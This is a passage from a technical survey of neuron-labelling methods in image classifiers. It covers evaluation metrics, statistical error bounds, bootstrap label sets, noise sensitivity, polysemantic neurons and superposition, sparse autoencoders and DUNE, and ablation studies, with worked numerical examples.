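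Most metrics can detect the broad label when more than about a tenth of the images contain the concept. But an ImageNet class covers only 0.1% of the images, and many of the concepts people look for in neurons are about as rare. The 85.6% for unit 150, the airplane unit, is also a balanced accuracy. It would barely change if the unit also responded to several other things that are rare in ImageNet.

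Oikarinen and colleagues stress that a metric can pass the tests and still be unreliable. In the missing-labels test, F1 and IoU scores fell for only 57% of neurons in the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, but both metrics passed because of their results in other settings. Cosine similarity becomes nearly useless when the same constant is added to all of a neuron's activations, although the next layer can cancel such a constant completely. Correlation has neither problem, and its score fell for at least 97% of neurons in every setting. It was also the best metric at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones in a separate comparison on units whose correct concept is known. However, most of those units were in final layers, and neurons in the middle of a network may behave differently.

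A good metric can still fail if the images are a biased sample. One common shortcut computes the correlation on a sample in which half the inputs are those that activate the neuron most strongly. This version failed the extra-labels test because it comes close to measuring precision alone. OpenAI's researchers scored GPT-4's labels for language-model neurons this way, which helps explain why Huang and colleagues found that some of the best-scoring labels described their neurons poorly.

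Tests with generated pictures have the opposite bias. A picture counts as showing the concept only if it was generated from a prompt for that concept, so the ordinary photographs used for comparison may also contain the concept without being labeled. The metrics that still work despite these missing labels are the ones that fail the missing-labels test. LINE, which searches for labels with an image generator, got its 95% success rate from a comparison of this type, so many of its labels could still be too narrow. One remedy is to use generated pictures only for recall, measure precision on real images, and combine the two into F1.

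### Asking people about more than the top images

Until 2025, no study with human raters had used a metric that passes both tests. Correlation was too expensive to measure this way because it depends on images across the entire collection. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that having three people check every image would cost about $600 per label. They reduced this to $0.72 by showing raters only 90 images per label, favouring images likely to affect the result and then weighting the answers to correct for this selection.

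The raters also made mistakes. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", they were wrong 13% of the time. If 10 of 10,000 images show a lizard, a rater with this error rate marks about 9 of those 10, but also wrongly marks about 1,300 images without one. The study therefore combined the ratings with estimates from SigLIP, a model that, like CLIP, scores how well a phrase fits an image.

The main experiment tested labels from five methods on 100 random neurons from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. The average correlation between label and activation ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, depending on the method, the network and the way of combining the ratings. Even at 0.24, the concept's presence accounts for about 6% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The best method was Linear Explanations, which fits the whole range of a neuron's activations. Two methods that use large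 language models, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, did no better overall than the older CLIP-Dissect, perhaps because they describe only the strongest activations.

Rating errors probably lowered these figures somewhat. In an automated version of the test, which used SigLIP instead of people, the best method scored 0.24 on the ResNet and 0.30 on the transformer. Every label in the experiment also named a single concept, so none could be right for a neuron that responds to several. Still, these five methods were the best of eight in the automated test, and their typical label described its neuron poorly.

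### How far a measured score can be from the true one

A label's score on a probing set is an estimate of the score it would get on an unlimited supply of images from the same source. Yan and colleagues proved a limit on the difference between the two. They treated labelling as machine learning in reverse, a search for a concept that matches part of a network rather than for a network that matches people's labels. Some of the tools that learning theory provides for bounding how much worse a trained network does on new data than on its training data therefore also apply to neuron labels.

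For a single concept, let r(δ) be a margin such that the measured score differs from the true score by more than r(δ) with probability at most δ. But the search compares many concepts and keeps the one with the highest score, which favours concepts whose scores happen to be too high on the probing set. If each of 1,000 candidates has a 5% chance of an error larger than the margin, about 50 scores would be off by that much, and the highest score could easily be one of them.

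The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not they are independent. So if each of the |C| candidates is allowed an error probability of δ/|C|, the total is at most δ. The theorem follows: with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

|measured score − true score| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every candidate at once.

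The chosen label's true score is then at most 2r(δ/|C|) below the best candidate's. In the worst case, the chosen label scored too high by r(δ/|C|) and the best candidate scored too low by the same amount.

The size of r depends on the metric. In the table, *n* is the number of probing images, ρ is the share of them that contain the concept, *m* is the number in which the neuron is active, the concept is present, or both, and ln is the natural logarithm. The last column shows the theorem's result for 10,000 images, 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence.

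| Metric | r(δ) for one concept | Margin in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) | 0.023 |
| AUROC | √(ln(2/δ) / 2ρ(1 − ρ)n) | 0.077 if ρ = 10%, 0.73 if ρ = 0.1% |
| IoU | √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) | 0.10 if m = 500, 0.51 if m = 20 |

For accuracy, δ/|C| is 0.05/1,000, so the logarithm is ln(40,000) ≈ 10.6, and √(10.6/20,000) ≈ 0.023. Every candidate's measured accuracy is therefore within about 0.023 of its true accuracy, and the chosen label's true accuracy is within about 0.046 of the best candidate's.

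Enlarging the vocabulary widens the margin only slightly, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Combining Broden's 1,197 concepts into formulas of three with AND, OR and AND NOT gives roughly 15 billion candidates, yet the margin for accuracy rises only to 0.037. For AUROC and IoU, rare concepts make the guarantee almost useless. Both metrics run from 0 to 1, so a margin of 0.73 or 0.51 excludes very little.

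The formula for the margin of error on IoU assumes that the images are independent draws and counts each image once. Network Dissection computes IoU over pixels, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so using millions of pixels as the sample size would give a margin that is too small.

### A label that is wrong every time and 99.8% accurate

Accuracy has the smallest margin in the table and converged fastest in simulations by Yan and colleagues, but it can be close to 100% for a wrong label when the neuron and the concept are both rare. If a neuron is active on 0.1% of images and the concept is present in another 0.1%, with no overlap, they disagree on only 0.2% of images. Accuracy is then 99.8%, even though the label is wrong every time the neuron is active. A concept that appeared in no image would score higher, at 99.9%.

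The guarantee allows such a label because it only puts the chosen label's score within 0.046 of the best one, and this label is within 0.002 of a perfect score. Shrinking the guaranteed difference to 0.002 would require about 5.3 million images. IoU gives the wrong label a score of 0 and a perfect one a score of 1, but its margin is wide because so few of the 10,000 images provide information about a concept this rare.

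A metric's speed of convergence means little unless researchers compare it with the gap between the metric's scores for correct and incorrect labels. Accuracy converges quickly for rare concepts because nearly every label gets nearly the same score. For these concepts, researchers can use a metric such as IoU and collect more images in which the neuron is active or the concept appears. If they select those images deliberately, they must weight them to match their natural frequency, or the score will apply only to the selected sample.

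### The same neuron on different photographs

The theorem covers new images only if they come from the same source as the probing set, and in practice they often don't. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection on a ResNet18 scene classifier twice, using two different photograph collections from Broden. On both collections, the same 123 neurons had an IoU above the usual 4% cut-off with some concept. The two labels were very different for 60 of these neurons (the paper's appendix gives 69). Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" on the ADE20K collection and "horse" on Pascal, and neuron 257 changed from "tent" to "bus".

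The collections contain very different images. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed. Directions did no better than neurons. For each of 32 common concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted one direction on each collection. Both directions usually predicted the concept well, but they were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1.

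Neuron 239 may have two labels because it responds to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that this is the usual explanation, since only 7 of the 69 neurons reached the cut-off for both of their concepts when tested on a single collection. But this check is weak for concepts that are rare in one of the collections because, as the previous section showed, a neuron's IoU with a very rare concept is low even if the neuron responds to every instance of it. If ADE20K has few horses, a low score for "horse" on ADE20K is not evidence that the neuron ignores horses.

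*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a similar problem in a language model, where a neuron seemed to encode song titles in one collection of sentences but not in others. The paper recommends testing on several datasets. For an image classifier, one of those datasets should resemble the images it will classify in use.

### Reporting several labels instead of one

If two labels have almost the same score, naming only the winner hides the doubt. Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique, to produce a set of plausible labels:

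1. Draw images at random from the probing set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the labelling method on this resampled set and record the winning label.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to the set until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 wins.

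This works with any labelling method and need not add much running time. In one trial with CLIP-Dissect, 100 repetitions added only about 30% to the running time, because the network had to process each image once.

The results varied widely between networks. In the table, ConvNeXt-Base is a newer convolutional network than ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. The last column gives the size of the set for 90% of the wins.

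| Network | Method | Share of runs won by the most frequent label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91% | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 28% | 7.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 54% | 5.6 |

A stable label can still describe its neuron poorly. Network Dissection's labels were most stable on ViT-B/16, but in the automated test by Oikarinen and colleagues, its labels for neurons in that type of network had an average correlation of only 0.03 with the neurons' activations, compared with 0.18 for CLIP-Dissect. The two studies adapted Network Dissection to transformers differently, so their results are only roughly comparable.

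Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. If the right label's true score exceeds all others by Δ, it wins whenever every measured score is within Δ/2 of its true value. The earlier theorem limits how often this condition fails. Treating the 100 runs as 100 tosses of a biased coin then gives a lower limit on the probability that the right label wins often enough to enter the set. The argument needs three assumptions, each of which is doubtful in practice.

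The right label has to be among the candidates, but LINE's results suggest that a fixed list often lacks it. The bootstrap does not detect this problem, because the closest available label may be chosen in every resample.

The correct label must also score clearly higher than the alternatives. Labels with similar meanings, such as "crosswalk" and "street scene", may score almost the same. In compositional explanations, the top formulas can be as close as 0.4 percentage points of IoU, which was the difference between La Rosa and Gilpin's exact search and beam search on ResNet18. To distinguish among 1,000 candidates with a gap that small at 95% confidence, the theorem would require about 1.3 million images in which the neuron is active or the concept is present.

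The last assumption, that the runs are independent, is the least realistic. The proof treats each resampled set as a fresh collection of photographs, but all 100 are drawn from the same one. If everything striped in the probing set is a zebra on dry grass, the same is true of every resample, and a neuron that responds to grass can get the label "stripes" every time. Chance errors in the original set also carry over to the resamples. Suppose that 5% of probing sets put a wrong label clearly ahead. It would be practically impossible for the right label to win five times or fewer with 100 independent sets, but with 100 resamples of a single set, this can happen almost whenever the original set is one of the misleading 5%.

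The win counts therefore measure how much a label depends on the particular images drawn, and a label that wins only 28% of the time deserves little trust. They are not the probability that the label is correct. Repeating the procedure on separately collected photographs would be a better test.

### Noise that people cannot see

Adding noise too faint to see to the probing images can change a neuron's label. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to the images used to probe a VGG-16 scene classifier. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changed 28.7% of the descriptions from MILAN, the captioning method, and 6.1% of the labels from Network Dissection in the last convolutional layer. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which still left the images looking unchanged, changed 41.8%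 of the MILAN descriptions and 17.6% of the Network Dissection labels.

Network Dissection's labels hardly changed in the early layers, which mostly detect colours and textures. MILAN may be more sensitive because it describes only the few images that activate a neuron most, and a little noise can change which images those are. Its descriptions are also free text, so Srivastava and colleagues had to decide when a new wording counted as a new meaning. They used an automatic similarity score and chose the cut-off by comparing 500 pairs of descriptions by hand. Some of the changes they counted may be just rewordings.

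Noise alters the neuron's activations as well as the images, so a new label isn't always an error. But noise this faint can only change the top-scoring label if another label scored almost as high, which is further evidence that a clear margin shouldn't be assumed. Srivastava and colleagues also showed that someone who controls the probing images can change labels on purpose, so an auditor should not rely on images supplied by the model's developer.

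### What no test of a label covers

All of these methods compare a neuron's activations with the presence of a concept, on images like those in the probing set. Neurons A and B in the zebra example would therefore get the same score on all 18 metrics, the same margin of error and the same bootstrap set, although only B affects the zebra score. Oikarinen and colleagues say that not measuring a neuron's effect on the output may be the most significant limitation of their framework. They consider this effect as important to describe as the neuron's inputs, and suggest that the two may need different descriptions.

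## Neurons that respond to several concepts, and concepts spread over many neurons

The tests in the previous section mostly compare a neuron with one concept at a time. That suits neurons that respond to a single concept, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and some concepts activate dozens of neurons. Both make it harder to tell what one neuron's activity contributed to a decision, so some researchers have looked for better units of analysis than neurons.

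### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to several concepts is neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert studied it in *Feature Visualization* (2017) by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. This technique usually produces one image, which may show only one of the things that activate the neuron, so they generated several images at once and penalised similarity between them. The images for neuron 55 showed cats, foxes and cars.

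In 2020, Olah and colleagues listed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs as the things the neuron responds to. They argued that it does not respond to something cats and cars share, because the generated images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Freiesleben suggests that people may see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies in three such images. He doubts that the images are good evidence of meaning at all, since they change with the starting noise and the settings. The accounts disagree about the third concept, which supports his doubt, although all three include cats and cars.

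According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, neurons with several unrelated meanings start to appear in layer 4d of InceptionV1. These neurons make the weights between layers hard to interpret. A positive weight from neuron 55 to a later neuron could mean that cats count in favour of whatever the later neuron detects, or that cars do, or both. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

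### How a label hides the second concept

Many labelling methods use only the images that activate a neuron most. If cats activate a neuron slightly more than cars do, all of these images may show cats, and the label will be "cat". *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. The inputs that cause lower activations are often very different and can't be reliably predicted from the highest activations. The paper therefore describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3·cat + 2·car.

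When a neuron responds to two concepts but its label names only one, the label's precision depends on how often each concept appears in the images. Suppose a neuron is active on every image that contains a cat or a car and on no others, and that no image contains both. If cats appear in 5% of the probing images and cars in 1%, the neuron is active on 6% of them, and the label "cat" has a precision of 5/6, or 83%. If the classifier is then used on street photographs, where cats still appear in 5% of images but cars appear in 20%, the neuron is active on 25% of them, and the precision of "cat" falls to 5/25, or 20%.

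| Score of the label "cat" | Cars in 1% of images | Cars in 20% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 83% | 20% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| IoU | 83% | 20% |
| Correlation | 0.91 | 0.40 |

The network has not changed. Correlation and IoU both passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, and both would have given this label a high score on the probing images. Collecting more images from the same source would not help, because the label's true score on that source is high. The label "cat or car" would score 100% in both places.

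The same mistake also leads to wrong explanations of the classifier's decisions. If the score for "tabby cat" gives this neuron a positive weight, every car raises that score too. Someone who reads the neuron as a cat detector would conclude that the classifier had detected a cat, and would be wrong four times out of five on the street photographs.

### More concepts than neurons

Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 comes to mix two concepts, cars and dogs. The car neuron described earlier is in layer 4c. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as dogs and cars rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

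The usual mathematical account starts from a linear model of a layer, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks:

h(x) ≈ α₁(x)φ₁ + α₂(x)φ₂ + … + αₘ(x)φₘ

Here h(x) is the list of the layer's activations for image *x*, φᵢ is the direction that stands for feature *i*, and αᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. The activation of neuron *j* is one entry in the list:

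hⱼ(x) ≈ α₁(x)φ₁ⱼ + α₂(x)φ₂ⱼ + … + αₘ(x)φₘⱼ

So a single neuron's activation is a weighted mixture of features. It reflects one feature alone only if every other feature's direction has a zero in position *j*. A space with *n* axes has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer has more features than neurons, their directions cannot all be perpendicular. But the number of directions that can be almost perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with *n*, so a large layer can hold many extra features with little overlap between any two.

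Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied when small networks store more features than they have neurons. They trained the networks on synthetic data to compress a list of features into fewer neurons and then recover the list. One network had two neurons for five features of varying importance. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

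The network can store rare features in the same two dimensions because they seldom occur together, and the false readings caused by a single feature can be removed. It reads a feature by measuring how far the activations point in that feature's direction, and neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with a strength of 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the other two readings are cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes all four false readings and leaves 0.69 for the feature that is present.

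When two features are present at once, the network can miss both and detect a third that is absent. Suppose the two are the third feature's neighbours. Each of them has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which becomes zero after the subtraction. The absent feature has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, and half of that remains.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is independently present in half of all images, two or more occur together in 81% of images. If each is present in 1%, that falls to about 0.1%, and the network gains three features with only rare errors.

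A neuron in the pentagon example can also get a misleading label. Suppose the network's two neurons can have negative activations, and the five features are cats, cars, bridges, guitars and flowers, in that order around the pentagon. If one neuron's axis points along the direction for cats, its activation is 1 for a cat, 0.31 for a car or a flower, and −0.81 for a bridge or a guitar. The inputs that activate it most strongly would all be cats, so it would be labeled a cat neuron, although it carries information about all five features.

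However, a neuron with several meanings is not proof of superposition. The 45-degree rotation of a dog neuron and a car neuron described earlier mixes two concepts across two neurons, even though each concept could have its own. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lecomte and others in which mixed neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for all the features. They regard the linear model as a useful approximation in some settings, but also cite representations that do not fit it.

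### Many neurons for one concept

If a concept's direction has a component along many neurons' axes, many neurons will respond to that concept. This may be why Network Dissection matched as many as 37 ResNet units with "airplane". But the overlap scores don't show whether the 37 are near-copies, respond to different views of an airplane, or each carry part of one direction. None of them is *the* airplane neuron, and removing one may have little effect while the others remain.

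Several neurons can together detect a concept that each detects poorly alone. Suppose neuron P responds to cats and cars, and neuron Q to dogs and cars. Cats and dogs each appear in 5% of images and cars in 1%, and no image contains more than one of the three. As a car detector, each neuron has a precision of only 1/6. But only cars activate both, so a later neuron that activates exactly when both are active detects cars perfectly.

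*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) divides the credit in such cases with the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to a team, over all the orders in which the team could assemble. Suppose a team's worth is its precision in detecting cars, with 0 for an empty team. P adds 17 points if it joins first and 83 if it joins after Q. The average is 50, so P and Q each get half the credit for a perfect detector.

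HINT takes its concepts from the categories of ImageNet and from the broader groups they belong to, such as "bird", "mammal" and "animal". For each concept, it has three steps:

1. Use the network's gradients, which show how small changes in activations affect an output, to find the positions in a layer's activation maps that matter to the concept.
2. Train a linear classifier to distinguish the activations at these positions from those for other concepts and for the background.
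3. Estimate each neuron's Shapley value by retraining this classifier with random subsets of neurons intact and the rest scrambled.

In VGG-19, neuron 445 contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", although the network's training labels named only specific categories. Neuron 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird classifier also responded to car wheels.

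Wang and colleagues then located birds in photographs using only the neurons with the highest scores for "animal", and counted a box as correct if its IoU with the true box exceeded 50%. In VGG-16, 66.6% of boxes were correct with the top 10% of neurons in one layer, and 64.8% with the top 80%. In ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 60.2% with the top 10% to 80.2% with the top 80%. They conclude that few neurons in VGG-16 are responsible for "animal", while most neurons in ResNet-50 contribute. Naming a single animal neuron would therefore leave out many more of the contributing neurons in ResNet-50 than in VGG-16.

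These scores describe the classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained, not the network's own output. A neuron can help one of these classifiers detect birds even if the network's later layers don't use it. HINT also averages the size of a neuron's effects and discards their sign, so a neuron that lowers the classifier's score for "bird" can rank as highly as one that raises it.

### Neurons that respond to what is missing

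A neuron that becomes less active when a concept appears also carries information about that concept. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. The simplest way to build such a neuron is to combine a positive weight with a negative one. Suppose a neuron adds 2 for the coat of an Irish setter, subtracts 3 for the snout of a spaniel, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. It outputs 2 for a setter alone, and 0 if a spaniel's snout is also visible. The images that activate it most all show setters, and they don't reveal the effect of the snout.

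Hesse and colleagues looked for this effect in networks trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in the final layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small square patch into a random corner. They used either a random patch or one from the image regions that activated the neuron most or least. The table gives the average activation.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
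|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, pasting in the least activating patches removed most of the activation, while pasting in random patches had little effect, so the damage that any pasted square does to an image can't explain the drop. The drop was smaller in the vision transformer.

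An "AND NOT" formula in a compositional explanation does not show that the excluded concept suppresses the neuron. "Flower AND NOT dining room", for example, only describes where the neuron was inactive in the probing images. When Hesse and colleagues pasted the excluded concept into images, the neurons they tested in VGG19 had an average activation of 2.51, compared with 2.53 for a random patch.

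Several neurons that supported one class also responded to the absence of a similar class. For example, a neuron important for "Border Collie" became less active when parts of a Leonberger, another dog breed, were visible. Hesse and colleagues based this finding on examples they inspected by eye, so the evidence does not show how common the pattern is.

An experiment with skin lesions shows that the absence of a feature can determine a classifier's answer. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch and no malignant one did. They used an existing correction meant to reduce the classifier's reliance on the patch when it predicts "benign". The corrected classifier recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, because a missing patch still counted as evidence of malignancy. Applying the correction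 to the "malignant" score as well raised recognition of malignant lesions with a patch to 43%.

To find out what suppresses a neuron, Hesse and colleagues search for the images that lower its activation most. They have to use the neuron's sum before the network sets negative values to zero, because after that step an image that strongly suppresses the neuron and one that has no effect on it both give an output of 0. In networks with this step, even labels fitted to the full range of outputs, like those of Oikarinen and Weng, miss the concepts that suppress a neuron.

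### Looking for directions instead

If concepts correspond to directions, researchers can try to recover them from the mixed neurons. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (O'Mahony et al., 2023) grouped the images that most activate a neuron and derived a separate direction from each group. A neuron that responded to peacocks and vans gave two directions, while a neuron that responded to dark backgrounds gave only one. The number of groups depends on a cut-off, though, and one neuron had three groups at 15 but two at slightly higher values. *PURE* (Dreyer et al., 2024) instead grouped the images by which earlier neurons had activated the neuron. This separated the concepts better than grouping by activations, as measured with CLIP.

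Sparse autoencoders search for many directions at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a much larger set of new units. Training adjusts it to minimise

‖h − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The list *z* holds the activations of the new units, and each column of *D* is the direction of one unit, so *Dz* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original activations *h*. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity in the new units, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with only a few of them. A larger λ gives fewer active units but usually a worse reconstruction. Variants limit activity in other ways, such as keeping only the largest activations (TopK) or learning a threshold for each unit (JumpReLU).

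Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, measured the trade-off on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without class labels. They compared the original neurons with the units from several methods, most of which produced eight times as many units as there were neurons. The table shows some of the results, on four measures:

- Coherence is how similar the inputs that most activate a unit are to one another.
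- Predictability is how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation over all the images, including the weak activations.
- Variation preserved is the share of the variation in the original activations that the reconstruction reproduces.
- Accuracy is the share of ImageNet photographs classified correctly from the reconstruction.

| Units | Coherence | Predictability | Variation preserved | Accuracy |
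|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100% | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 47.8% | 77.6% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 99.97% | 84.3% |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 88.6% | 82.2% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100% | 84.3% |

The JumpReLU autoencoder reproduced the activations almost perfectly, but its units were less coherent than the original neurons. The Archetypal autoencoder made the units three times as predictable but lost 15% of the variation and three percentage points of accuracy. Losing accuracy did not always make units more coherent, since the basic autoencoder lost the most accuracy and its units were still less coherent than the original neurons.

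### Splitting a neuron without changing the network

DUNE, the method in the last row, avoids reconstruction errors by splitting each neuron into subunits that add up to it. It collects the inputs that activate the neuron most and calculates how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to each activation. It then groups inputs with similar contributions, using an algorithm that determines the number of groups, and creates one subunit per group. If an earlier neuron contributes mainly to one group, that group's subunit gets the entire weight from that neuron. Otherwise, several subunits share the weight equally.

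Suppose the cat-and-car neuron computes 2·fur + 3·headlight + 1·edge. Fur contributes when there is a cat, headlights contribute when there is a car, and edges contribute to both. DUNE would split the neuron into

cat part = 2·fur + 0.5·edge
car part = 3·headlight + 0.5·edge.

For a photograph of a cat in which fur and edge are both 1, the cat part is 2.5 and the car part is 0.5, which add up to the neuron's original value of 3. The parts add up to the original value for every image, because the weights of the subunits add up to the original weights.

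DUNE's subunits had the best coherence and predictability scores of all the methods compared. But when three AI models rated coherence, DUNE came second to Semi-NMF, which preserved only 57% of the variation. DUNE's subunits are still far from perfectly predictable from a single concept. Because the method starts from the strongest activations, it can miss a concept that activates the neuron only weakly. It also splits each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons may represent the same concept, and a concept can remain spread over many units.

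### Do cleaner units explain decisions?

The coherence and predictability scores measure only detection, so the stripe detector in the zebra example would get a perfect score on both even though its weight is 0.

An explanation based on a sparse autoencoder's units describes how the classifier would treat the autoencoder's reconstruction. If the reconstruction leaves out 15% of the variation, the reason for a particular decision may lie in the missing part, even if the average loss of accuracy is small. The units can also vary between training runs. When Bağcı and colleagues trained the Archetypal autoencoder three times on the same data, the average similarity between matched units was about 87%, the highest of the autoencoders they tested. Repeated runs of DUNE reached about 92%.

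DUNE comes closer to explaining a decision, because it can divide a neuron's effect exactly. If the cat-and-car neuron has a weight of 2 in a class score, it adds 6 points to that score for the cat photograph above, 5 through the cat part and 1 through the car part. Someone using an ordinary label would attribute all 6 points to "cat".

However, exactness does not show that the division is right, because splitting the weights at random would also give parts that add up to the original neuron, with the same 100% and the same accuracy. Later layers receive only the sum, so the network cannot use the cat part separately from the car part. Evidence for DUNE's particular split must therefore come from how coherent the parts are and what happens when researchers change them.

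Bağcı and colleagues tried such changes in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. They asked it, for example, whether a photograph contained a cake, and identified the subunits that contributed most to the answer "yes". Suppressing these subunits often removed the cake from the model's description. At the same rate of removal, the descriptions kept more of the other objects than when original neurons or autoencoder units were suppressed. This is causal evidence that the subunits separate concepts in a way that affects the output. But they chose the subunits by their effect on the answer, not by labels based on the images that activated them most, so the experiment did not test whether such labels would have identified the right subunits. They also suppressed the subunits by setting them to negative multiples of their maximum activation, values that ordinary photographs may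 never produce.

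## Removing neurons to see whether the classifier depends on them

Ablation, which fixes a neuron's activation (usually at zero), is the most direct way to find out whether a classifier uses the neuron. Two well-known ablation studies from 2018 seemed to contradict each other, but both were right because they measured the damage differently. One found that neurons strongly selective for one class were no more important than the rest. The other found that removing a single neuron could take away much of a classifier's ability to recognise a particular class.

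### Selective neurons that hardly mattered

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured how strongly each neuron prefers one class with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron with the same average for every class and 1 for a neuron active for only one class. If the average is 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else, the index is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

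They then set one neuron at a time to zero across its whole activation map and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. They did this in a small network that classifies handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

If a network depended mainly on its selective neurons, ranking neurons by selectivity would give a similar order to ranking them by how much damage their removal causes. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For MNIST it was 0.095, so selectivity was almost unrelated to importance. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative relation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Selective neurons were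 no more important than others in the ImageNet network either. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand networks through highly selective neurons may be misleading.

However, class selectivity does not measure whether a neuron detects a concept. If grass appeared in half of the images of every class, a perfect grass detector would have a class selectivity of 0. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for features.

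They also found that the importance of single neurons varies between networks. Ablation harmed networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels more than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, ablation harmed the five that did best on new images less than the five that did worst. An ablation result for one trained network may therefore not hold for another of the same design.

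### Why an average over 365 classes hides the damage

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but recorded the accuracy of each class separately. In one of their networks, an AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of scene, a neuron in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing this neuron lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom".

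These figures are compatible because the test set has the same number of images for every class, so the overall drop is simply the average of the 365 class drops. Together, the two bedroom-like classes contribute

(23 + 15) / 365 ≈ 0.10 points.

Even if accuracy on one class fell from 100% to 0%, overall accuracy would drop by only 100/365, or 0.27 points. Removing a neuron also slightly improves accuracy on a few classes, which offsets some of the loss. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found a similar effect in an audio model, where removing neurons used for classical music and jazz improved recognition of country and pop.

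Removing other neurons had effects similar to removing the bed neuron. Removing any single neuron from the AlexNet's three tested layers lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but removing any one of more than half the neurons in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

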